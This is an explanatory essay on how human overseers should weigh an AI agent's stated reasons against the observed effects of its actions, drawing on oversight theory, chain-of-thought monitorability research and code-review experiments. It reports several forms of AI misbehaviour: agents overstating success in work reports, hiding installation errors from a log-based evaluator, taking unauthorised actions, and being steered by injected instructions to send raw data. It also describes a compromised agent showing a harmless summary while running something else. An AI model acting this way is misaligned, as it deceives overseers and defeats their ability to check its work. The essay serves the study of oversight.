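# Should human overseers judge an AI agent's stated reasons or the effects of its actions?

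## What a person sees when an AI agent asks for approval

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools to do things like run commands on a computer, edit files or send messages, usually in a long series of steps towards a goal set by a person. Some steps can do lasting damage, so most products let a person stop the agent at certain points and decide whether it may continue. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval during the work. The overseer, or reviewer, is the person who approves, refuses or checks the agent's actions.

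An overseer can judge a request for approval by the agent's stated reasoning, by the action's effect, or by both. The stated reasoning is everything the agent offers about why it acts, from a one-line description to a long report. The effect is what the action changes in the world, as recorded or predicted independently of the agent's account. An overseer who uses both must also decide which should come first. The choice matters most when the two conflict, which can happen even with a very ordinary request.

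### One deletion, seen four ways

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder before a release. The developer uses Git, a program that stores past versions of the files they choose to track. Git doesn't track the folder's compiled output, a temporary directory, or a directory named `measurements`, which holds three weeks of instrument readings. The readings were too large for Git, so the developer added them to its list of files to ignore.

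The agent asks to run `git clean -f -d -x`, describing the action as "Remove leftover build files" and adding that old build output might otherwise slip into the release. The command deletes the untracked files in the folder, and `-x` includes files on the ignore list. Neither the description nor the command looks odd. *Stashing and Cleaning*, a chapter of Git's handbook, lists removing build products as a normal use of `-x`, but also warns that there is often "no retrieving" what the command deletes.

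To learn what the command would do in this particular folder, someone has to look at the folder. Replacing `-f` with `-n` makes Git do a dry run, which lists what the command would remove without deleting anything. Here the list has three entries, including `measurements`. This list is the predicted effect, and it is the first sign that the readings would be deleted. The recorded effect is the set of files that are gone after the command runs, which a comparison of the folder before and after would show. It can differ from the prediction because a colleague's script may save a new file between the dry run and the deletion, or the operating system may block the removal of a file that another program has open.

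The overseer could judge the agent's account, the exact command, the predicted effect or the recorded effect. The account in this case is true but incomplete. The build files do disappear, but so do the readings, which the agent may not have known about. The command alone doesn't show this harm, because the same command would be harmless in a folder without readings. The recorded effect shows what happened, but only after it is too late to refuse.

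An action's effect can depend on earlier steps that an approval prompt doesn't show. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Hostile instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable. Sending the file would break the user's restriction because its contents came from the raw invoices, but a prompt that shows only the next step leaves that out. They therefore built an approval screen that quotes the user's original restriction, shows the pending action as captured by a recorder that never reads the agent's account, and separately states the combined consequence, with links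 to the recorded events behind it. Where the record has gaps, their monitor returns "unknown" instead of treating the action as safe.

### Prompts, plans, diffs and pull requests

The most common request is the permission prompt, which asks the overseer to allow one action before it runs. Anthropic reproduces one in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code. It shows a description, "Run the test suite", above the exact command, `npm test`, and a note that the command requires approval. The overseer can accept, accept and let matching commands run without asking in future, hand later decisions to an automated reviewer (a separate model that approves or blocks actions), or refuse. A similar prompt for the deletion would show the description and the command but would not list the three directories. Wang and colleagues compared how much the prompts in their survey show. The fullest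 displays, diffs and plans, came with rarer kinds of approval, while the everyday prompt for a single command typically showed the raw command on one line.

Whether a person sees an approval prompt depends on the agent's settings. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the person before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. New terminal sessions now start in auto mode, where an automated reviewer makes most of these decisions. By default, the reviewer blocks `git clean -fd`, on the presumption that the command would discard uncommitted work. Claude Code goes back to prompting the person when one of their own rules requires it, or after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can access. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*,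 Codex asks for approval when an action would cross those limits, so deleting a file in a writable project folder may not require approval.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes out what it intends to do. In most sessions, it cannot edit the project until a person approves the plan. That single approval can let the agent carry out the whole plan in auto mode, or the overseer can choose to check each edit as it comes. When the overseer approves the plan, the edits have had no effects yet, so the overseer is judging the agent's forecast of its work.

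A diff shows the lines that a change adds to or removes from files. A developer may see one in a prompt before the agent makes an edit, or afterwards, when reviewing edits they let run. The diff shows exactly how the text changes, but the reader still has to work out what the text will do when it runs. An ordinary Git diff also covers only tracked files, so if the agent deletes the readings, which Git never tracked, a later diff of the project won't show the deletion.

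A pull request, which usually comes at the end of a task, is a proposed code change with a written description, submitted for review before anyone merges it into the main project. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, shows the description, the diff and the results of automated tests on separate tabs. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, requests review when it has finished a coding task, but the automated workflows that usually run tests do not start on its changes by default. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a person must first inspect the changes and click to allow the workflows, because they can have access to passwords and other secrets. A reviewer may therefore have to approve running the workflows based on the description and the diff, before those workflows have produced any test results.

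### What the agent writes about its own work

An agent's stated reasoning includes texts written at different times for different readers. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is what a model writes for itself before it answers or acts. Overseers often see little of it. Codex withholds it even from its automated reviewer, which receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' real work with coding agents. Only 670 contained any reasoning trace, and the median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the collection holds summaries rather than the full reasoning.

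An AI agent writes a description for a reviewer who is about to decide whether to approve its work. This may be a line on a permission prompt, a plan, or the text of a pull request. When the work is over, the agent explains it, usually in a final report, which may be all that a developer who stepped away reads.

Researchers can check that final report against the log of the agent's actions, because the surrounding software, not the agent, writes the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven, and that a model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. A good summary leaves out routine file reads, so these figures measure how much the report covers and are only weak evidence of whether it is honest.

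Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used the same collection to study the accuracy of agents' reports in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found that 162 (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. The count therefore includes overconfident claims as well as false ones. Among cases where a user objected and the agent then admitted the fault, the most common fault by far was overstating success. One agent, asked to repair a database, added code to create some missing tables and told the user that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all the instructions it should have run did. The agent had really made the edit and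 its explanation was plausible, so the user discovered the fault only by trying the result.

### Misses, false alarms and the approval rate

To compare ways of reviewing, researchers need to measure both the miss rate, which is the share of harmful actions that a reviewer approves, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions that a reviewer refuses. How much each rate matters in practice depends on the base rate, which is the share of all reviewed actions that are harmful.

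Two imaginary reviewers receive the same 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful, a base rate of 3 per cent. The careful reviewer reads every request, while the careless one reads none and refuses about one in 33 at random.

| Reviewer | Harmful, approved | Harmful, refused | Harmless, approved | Harmless, refused | Approval rate | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 27 | 967 | 3 | 97% | 10% | 0.3% |
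| Careless | 29 | 1 | 941 | 29 | 97% | 97% | 3% |

Both approve 970 requests. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

approval rate = *b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*)

and a single approval rate fits many combinations of *m* and *f*. When harm is rare, the miss rate hardly enters the total. In this example a reviewer could go from catching every harmful request to catching none, and the approval rate would rise by only three percentage points.

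Real figures are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It may well be right about the reflex, but a high approval rate would result both from approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person handles more requests, and from the careful reviewing shown in the table. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, so experimenters usually plant some harmful ones.

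A low miss rate is not enough on its own either, since a reviewer who refuses everything misses nothing. Hossain and colleagues therefore report the share of harmful requests that people approve together with the share of legitimate ones. Their participants each judged six harmful and six harmless requests, and people may look harder when half the requests are harmful than when almost none are. When harmful actions are rare, most refusals can also be of harmless ones. If ten of 10,000 actions are harmful, a reviewer who misses one of the ten and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the rest will refuse nine harmful actions and about a hundred harmless ones.

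### When one author chooses the change and the story

Nobody planned the mismatch in the deletion or in the database repair. The account was incomplete or too hopeful, and a dry run or a restarted server was enough to expose it. A disguised malicious patch, a code change built to do harm while looking like ordinary work, is a harder test because its author chooses both the change and the description. The description can fit the visible diff line for line, so their agreement is weak evidence of safety. An overseer can't simply judge the effects instead, because tests show only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, and the author may have picked a change whose harm lies elsewhere. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that a compromised agent can even show a harmless summary on a permission prompt while a different action runs.

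One argument for judging an agent's stated reasons is that they can explain the purpose of an action. Deleting `measurements` is a disaster in one project and the purpose of the task in another, but the list of deleted files is the same in both. Reasons are also quick to read and are available before a plan has any effects. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* advises reviewers to understand the motivation behind a change so that their review stays targeted. Overseers who judge reasons risk overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong.

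People who favor judging effects can reply that the readings are gone whatever the agent meant, and that the dry run revealed the danger without any reference to the agent's motives. But predictions take time and can be incomplete, and a record of the effects comes too late if nobody can undo the action.

An overseer who uses both the agent's account and the action's effect still has to choose which to examine first. Reading the account first helps the overseer know where to look, but they may not check anything it leaves out. Inspecting the effect first lets them form an independent view and then judge whether the stated purpose explains the effect, but this takes longer and may be too difficult for someone who does not know the project. The stated purpose can also come from the person who set the task. On the screen that Hossain and colleagues designed, for example, the user's own restriction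 appears above the pending action.

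## Theory: when a stated reason is evidence and when an observed effect is

A convincing reason is evidence that an action is safe only if harmful actions come with convincing reasons less often than safe ones do. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Written with odds, the rule is

odds of harm after the evidence = odds of harm before it × P(evidence | harmful) ÷ P(evidence | safe)

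where P(evidence | harmful) is the probability of seeing the evidence when the action is harmful. The last part, one probability divided by the other, is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the evidence should leave the overseer's estimate where it was, however persuasive it sounds.

### A good explanation against an imperfect check

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful. The agent offers a convincing reason for 95 per cent of its safe actions and for 90 per cent of its harmful ones. The overseer also has a check on effects, such as a trial run in a copy of the project, which flags 80 per cent of harmful actions and 2 per cent of safe ones. Over 100,000 actions the numbers come out like this:

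| What the overseer learns | Harmful actions | Safe actions | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| The reason is convincing | 90 | 94,905 | 0.095% |
| The reason is unconvincing | 10 | 4,995 | 0.2% |
| The check raises a flag | 80 | 1,998 | 3.8% |
| The check raises no flag | 20 | 97,902 | 0.02% |

A convincing reason barely changes the risk that an action is harmful, whereas a flag multiplies it by nearly 40. Most flagged actions are still harmless, but an overseer who inspected all 2,078 of them would find 80 harmful ones, compared with about two in a random sample of the same size. The overseer also shouldn't dismiss a flag because the agent gives a convincing reason. If the reason and the flag are independent once we know whether the action is harmful, the reason lowers the risk of a flagged action only from 3.8 per cent to 3.7.

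These figures are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the 90 per cent. For a convincing reason to be as reassuring as a clean check, harmful actions would have to come with one only about 19 per cent of the time. There are ordinary grounds to expect a much higher figure. In the deletion described earlier, an honest agent that doesn't know about the instrument readings would write "Remove leftover build files" whether or not the readings were in the folder, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

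Training can raise the figure further. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), about agents that do AI safety research, argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. If the agent is rewarded for approval, training removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they find plausible.

The same rule applies to effects. The check in the table is useful because harmful actions trigger it 40 times as often as safe ones. A check of the wrong thing could also have a likelihood ratio of 1.

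### Facts that only the agent knows

An overseer might still want the agent's reasons, because the agent often knows something about an action that the result doesn't show. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this difficulty the informed oversight problem. His example was an overseer who wants to train an agent to make original art but can't tell an original picture from a plagiarised one. The agent knows where the picture came from, but an overseer with much better judgement about art could still not know, because originality depends on the picture's history.

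Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a more formal version. A strong overseer B, whose preferences are described by a utility function *U*, watches a weaker agent A. A produces an action *y*, and B rewards it with B(*y*), an estimate of how good the action is. If this estimate is efficient relative to A, meaning that A can't predict which way it is wrong, then as far as A can tell, the actions that earn the most reward are also the ones that best serve *U*. If A can predict the errors, it can earn more reward by exploiting them. This can happen even if B is more intelligent overall, because A produced *y* and may know things about it that B doesn't.

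*Informed oversight* considers one remedy, letting the overseer see the agent's thought process along with the action. The overseer could then use everything the agent knows, but would first have to understand something about how the agent thinks.

Another approach is to reward explanations. Christiano raised the possibility of training an agent to produce an action and an explanation together, with a reward equal to the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating. Suppose an agent copies a picture and attaches a vague note. It gets a rating of 9 for the picture and 1 for the note's informativeness. If the note names the source instead, the rating falls to 2 and the score for informativeness rises to 5. The agent gets a total of 10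 with the vague note and only 7 with the informative one, so it learns to be vague. Explanations are then least informative in the cases where the overseer needs them.

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes deterrence instead. This requires two things that are hard to obtain: a set of possible hints, at least one of which would let the overseer detect the concealment, and an estimate of how likely detection is.

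The informed oversight problem is a good reason to give overseers more information than the finished product contains. It is a weaker reason to give them the agent's own account, since a log of the files and web pages the agent opened might be enough to show whether it plagiarized.

### Effects that arrive too late

Sometimes the overseer has to decide without an effect to judge. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun built a general argument on this in *The spectrum* (2022), written for the research organisation Ought. They distinguish process-based from outcome-based machine learning systems. In process-based systems, people break a task into steps they understand and supervise the reasoning in each step. In outcome-based systems, developers optimise the whole system on its final results.

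People trust many things because of the process behind them. Stuhlmüller and Byun observe that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because it was built from well-understood modules and its deployment followed a well-understood plan. The engineers could not have launched a few hundred telescopes to find the best design. Gathering outcomes is also "somewhere between expensive and impossible" for decades-long forecasts and much of public policy. Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that a system optimised on outcomes will eventually find ways to raise the measurement without improving the thing it measures, for example by compromising sensors.

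Requests for approval raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A scheduled job may not run until next month, and nobody can unsend an email after seeing its effect. Other effects occur only under certain conditions. If a change to a payment program's rounding rule causes an error in one record in 10,000, a test on 100 random records has about a 1 per cent chance of exposing the fault (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰), so a clean result barely changes the probability that the fault exists. A reviewer who reads the code and asks why the rule changed has some chance of finding it.

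There is evidence for supervising steps in mathematics, where the written steps are most of the product. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model trained on feedback about each step was much more reliable than one trained on final answers. It leaves open how far this result extends beyond mathematics. The idea remains in use, and a 2025 update to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* notes that it is now also called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric, and that the history of machine learning has mostly favoured it.

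In the systems that Ought recommends, the supervised steps produce the result, so any error in it must come from those steps. An agent's plan or description may have much less to do with how it chose its action, so an overseer who reads it is supervising the process only if the text matches how the agent made that choice.

### What a reasoning trace needs to be useful

The reasoning trace is the likeliest place for such a match, because a model writes it while working out what to do. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out a chain of conditions for learning anything from one. The text has to be legible and faithful to the model's actual reasoning, and something has to check it and catch harmful behaviour. Before any of that, the trace must exist and the model must need it for complex reasoning, since a model that can work out a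 harmful plan internally needn't write the plan down. At the end of the chain, the trace has to add something to what the actions already show. (A later section takes up how much it adds for automated reviewers.)

Legibility is the easiest condition to judge. Davies and Bearman propose that a language model, calibrated against human ratings, score text from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). Some current traces are already hard to read. When OpenAI published examples from a case of agent misbehaviour, it printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the original traces.

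A perfectly readable trace can still be unfaithful, and Davies and Bearman describe three ways this happens:

- The model settles on an answer first and then composes a justification. Researchers test for this by planting a cue that changes the answer and seeing whether the trace mentions it.
- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing a trace, but the words don't reflect the computation. Altering the trace and watching whether performance drops as expected can reveal this.
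- The model encodes information in its choice or order of words. If a paraphrase with the same apparent meaning makes the model do worse, the exact wording was carrying something that a normal reader would miss.

No single test covers all of these. Under Bayes' rule, unfaithfulness matters because it makes innocent-looking traces more common among harmful actions. But a trace can be faithful even if the agent is poorly informed. A faithful trace from the agent that planned to run `git clean` couldn't mention readings the agent had never noticed, but it might show that the agent never listed the folder's contents, which an attentive overseer could act on.

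The conditions are becoming harder to meet. As Davies and Bearman report, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra can also do many more tasks without a trace, and has substantially more control over what its trace contains, than two earlier OpenAI models. Google DeepMind described the traces of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than those of past models, though still legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. As Davies and Bearman point out, a model that can shape its trace won't necessarily use that ability to mislead. But it probably couldn't mislead deliberately without it.

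Finally, evidence helps overseers only if somebody looks at it. In an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents took unauthorised actions. OpenAI later judged that its trace-monitoring system would likely have caught the activity if the system had been running.

### The camera and the diamond

The best-known argument against judging an AI only by its observed effects, even when its stated reasons are this fragile, comes from the Alignment Research Center, a research group that Christiano founded. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The controls are too complicated for the owner, so an AI operates them. One part of the AI takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People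 rate the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted footage scores best.

Some action sequences stop the thief, while others swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. All of them produce footage that appears to show the diamond in place, and they are too complex for a person to tell apart by reading them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reduces the problem to two worlds with identical observations, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has taken it and the camera has been hacked. The likelihood ratio of the footage is exactly 1, so watching it more carefully can't help.

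Christiano and colleagues consider independent sensors, such as extra cameras, a sensible precaution. They don't want to depend on them, partly because a capable enough system may find a plan that fools all of them. They also think it is dangerous to be adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

Their alternative has the overseer ask for statements again. The prediction model must in some sense represent the tampering, or it couldn't predict the false footage, so they would train a "reporter" to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those scenes. The direct translator puts the prediction model's representation of the scene into human terms. The human simulator answers with whatever a person watching the footage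 would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage misleads people, which is when the overseer needs the reporter. Training on scenes people understand gives no clear reason to expect a translator rather than a simulator, and any labelling mistakes favour the simulator.

This is deliberately a worst-case argument, about a planner that searches through an enormous number of actions that nobody can follow. An overseer who lists a folder's contents from an account the agent can't access is in a much better position than the owner of the vault. The argument is stronger when the agent can tamper with the instrument used to observe effects. Coding agents, for example, can often edit the tests used to judge their work, and a passing test is weaker evidence if the agent rewrote it.

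### What a partly sighted evaluator rewards

An agent doesn't need to tamper with a camera if the evaluator sees only a log and the agent can keep things out of it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when developers train an agent on judgements based on such a log. The developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outcomes, a model learns from their choices how much reward each outcome deserves, and the agent is trained to maximise that reward.

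Their main theorem rests on several assumptions. The agent sees the full state of its environment, while the evaluator sees only observations, and the same events always produce the same observations. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and tends to choose the option with the higher expected value under that belief, more reliably as the gap grows. The training method treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, and it has enough comparisons to learn exactly how good each course of events looks to the evaluator.

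Let *G* be the true value of a course of events and *G*ₒ the value it appears to have, given what the evaluator sees and believes. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its average true value is *J* and its average apparent value *J*ₒ. The evaluator's overestimation error for a course of events is *G*ₒ − *G* when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the underestimation error is *G* − *G*ₒ when that is positive and zero otherwise. Write *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ for the policy's averages of the two errors. Lang and colleagues then define two kinds of failure relative to some reference policy:

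- Deceptive inflation: *E*⁺ is higher than under the reference policy, and so is *J*ₒ. The agent looks better, and the evaluator overrates it more.
- Overjustification: *E*⁻ is lower than under the reference policy, and so is *J*. The evaluator underrates the agent less, but the agent does less good.

Now take a policy that is truly best but doesn't look best, and one that looks best but isn't. According to the theorem, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the policy that is best. The proof needs little more than subtraction. For any policy,

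*J*ₒ − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

Moving from the best policy to the best-looking one raises *J*ₒ and lowers *J*, so the left side goes up. The right side must go up too, so *E*⁺ has risen or *E*⁻ has fallen. A rise in *E*⁺ meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and a fall in *E*⁻ meets the definition of overjustification.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software. The agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages by adding a short instruction to the command, but a failure hidden this way subtracts 6, because the user dislikes hidden failures. The evaluator sees only the log. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped there or tried CUDA, failed and hid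 the failure.

The results depend on how likely the installation is to succeed and on how strongly the evaluator suspects a hidden failure after seeing the short log:

| Policy after the driver | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
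| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the case with even chances of success, an openly logged failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the evaluator rates it correctly. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, but the evaluator sees only a short log and thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped, which is worth 1. The evaluator therefore rates the short log at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2, so the worst outcome looks better than an openly logged failure. Hiding errors appears to be worth 4.5 on average, compared with 3.5 for open logging, so training selects this behavior, which is called deceptive inflation.

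In the other case, the installation will probably fail, and the agent should stop. But the evaluator is so suspicious that stopping looks terrible to it, while a visible failure proves that the agent hid nothing. Training therefore selects the attempt with open logging, worth −2.5, over stopping, worth 1, which is called overjustification. In this example, whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, ordinary training can't find the best policy at any level of suspicion. Making the evaluator more suspicious without letting it see more only leads training to a different bad policy.

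One possible fix is to make the training method account for what the evaluator could and couldn't see. This led to the best policy in three of four small simulations where ordinary training had gone wrong. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback contains too little information to rule out a reward for suppressing them.

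The theorem is about training, and an overseer can't use it to decide how much to trust a particular log. It also doesn't show that overseers should judge reasons rather than effects. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and leave aside the case where an agent tells people about its results, such as a system that assures investors their assets are growing when they aren't. A permission prompt that includes the agent's own description is closer to that harder case. Overjustification also takes up the reviewer's time. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly hour with an advisor going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

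### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Logs and reasons are weak evidence when the overseer has to accept them as given, but a reason can also show the overseer where to look. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. They say this is why explanations so often fail to help in experiments, which a later section discusses.

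Fok and Weld give the example of an AI solving a maze. If the AI reports only that a way out exists, a person must trust it or solve the maze, but if it draws the path, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare the drawn path to a certificate in computer science. Finding a way to colour the points of a network with three colours, so that no two connected points match, can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

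On this view, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than whether the person can check the explanation. This is compatible with the conditions for reasoning traces because overseers can use an agent's text in different ways. An overseer who reads a trace to learn what the agent is trying to do needs it to be faithful. But if the agent writes that the lab server holds a second copy of the readings, the overseer can check the server, and it doesn't matter why the agent mentioned the copy. The statement alone may have a likelihood ratio close to 1, but the result of the check can have one much further from 1.

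Whether people check an AI's answer depends on how much effort checking takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice people make by weighing effort against benefits. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked, which takes no effort. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy compared with the alternatives. If following the explanation is about as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to follow it.

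They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In the first study, highlighting the suggested path made no difference to overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50, which were hard to solve unaided. In later studies, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, and it also fell when a correct answer paid more. The design favoured explanations, because whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, and anyone who followed the path could find the error. An agent's explanation of a bad action might not contain an error that is so easy to find.

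The same weighing applies to the deletion. Suppose that replacing the readings would take 120 hours of work, that the risk is 1 in 1,000 and that a check catches 80 per cent of harmful actions. The check saves 0.001 × 0.8 × 120 hours on average, or just under six minutes. By this arithmetic, an overseer who would need ten minutes to search the project by hand is better off approving the command unread, but a dry run that takes a few seconds is easily worth doing.

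What an explanation claims matters as much as how easily the overseer can check it. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where a person must decide which is nearest. They expect that drawing the shortest path to the recommended exit would not help much, because the person would still have to work out the other two, but that drawing the shortest path to each of the three would help. The agent's stated reason, "Remove leftover build files", is like the single path. The overseer can confirm that the build files are on the dry run's list and still approve a command that deletes the readings. If the agent had claimed that the command would remove only build files, the same three-entry list would have shown the claim to be false.

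## Experiments on people reviewing code changes

A dry run of a deletion lists the files it will remove, but for most code changes the overseer has to work out the effect by reading the diff. To measure how well people do this, experimenters plant vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in the code and count how many reviewers report them.

In a study published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so they may have differed partly in how readily they reported a problem.

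Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, used a task closer to an ordinary pull request. They showed 146 people, most of them software practitioners, a Java change of about 140 lines for managing employees' holidays. Each person saw one of two versions. The first pasted an employee ID into a database query without checking it, so an attacker could enter part of a query instead of an ID and get back records they shouldn't see. This is SQL injection, a textbook vulnerability. The second accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. The reviewers didn't know the study was about security.

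Fifty-two of the 80 reviewers shown the SQL injection reported it, but only 14 of the 66 shown the unchecked number did, although both versions of the code make the same mistake of trusting their input and are equally simple to fix. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which about half the reviewers found. Reviewers who found that bug were not significantly more or less likely to find the vulnerability, which is evidence against the idea that those who missed the vulnerability were just careless or had stopped reading at the first problem.

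The experimenters then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming its type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 more found the unchecked number. Even after this hint, 60 of the 146 people who had seen the flawed lines couldn't identify the vulnerability. Some had mistaken the ordinary bug for it.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

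Real reviewers are rarely warned that the code is definitely flawed, but a team can easily ask them to think about security. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of asking on 150 people, using a 160-line change that registers users for a web service. The change had two flaws. When a database query failed, the code wrote the whole query to a log, including the user's email address and unencrypted password. The code also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, which attackers have long been able to defeat.

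The researchers told all the reviewers to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests. One group of 33 got no further instruction, and a group of 41 was also told that the researchers were interested in security issues. Two more groups got the same security instruction and a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or a short one with seven items that all applied to this change.

| Year | Flaw | Instruction | Found it | Missed it |
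|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | SQL injection | Review the change | 52 of 80 | 35% |
| 2021 | SQL injection | Look again, there is a vulnerability | 65 of 80 in total | 19% |
| 2021 | Unchecked number | Review the change | 14 of 66 | 79% |
| 2021 | Unchecked number | Look again, there is a vulnerability | 21 of 66 in total | 68% |
| 2022 | Password in log | Review the change | 1 of 33 | 97% |
| 2022 | Password in log | Look for security issues | 19 of 41 | 54% |
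| 2022 | MD5 | Review the change | 7 of 33 | 79% |
| 2022 | MD5 | Look for security issues | 25 of 41 | 39% |

In Braz and colleagues' experiment, the security instruction roughly tripled the probability that a reviewer would find at least one flaw, from 24 per cent (8 of the 33 reviewers without it) to 72 per cent (84 of the 117 in the other three groups). Braz and colleagues report an eightfold increase in probability, but that figure is an odds ratio, since the odds rose from 8 : 25 to 84 : 33. Tripling the probability is still a very large effect for a sentence or two of instruction. The checklists had no measurable further effect, even though the short one pointed towards both flaws.

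The reviewers' explanations suggest two causes. Some had been reading for structure and style, a problem the instruction helps with. Others didn't know that MD5 was unsafe, and they couldn't have learned this from the instruction or the checklist. One person assumed that somebody else would do a separate security assessment.

Surveys and other experiments also suggest that most reviewers don't think about security by default. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers what they focus on during review, only 9 mentioned security. Once asked about security, 111 said they always consider it. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* reports a preregistered experiment with 124 freelance developers, whose attention to security was intermittent and varied in focus.

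People who approve an agent's work can mean very different things by "I read the diff." Someone who reads a diff for general quality usually hasn't checked whether it leaks passwords. Asking a specific question, such as what the code writes to the log when it fails, is likely to help more than another general reading.

Every change in both experiments contained a flaw, so they couldn't measure the false alarm rate, which an overseer also needs to know. Reviewers who are looking for trouble may object to harmless changes more often, as the 2013 result suggests. Reviewers who missed a flaw also may not have approved the change, since they could have sent the code back for another reason.

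### What a diff leaves out

In these experiments, the experimenters made sure that reviewers could find the flaws from the lines on the screen alone. Reviewers often lack this advantage, because what a program does after a change also depends on unchanged code, the libraries it uses, its configuration and its inputs.

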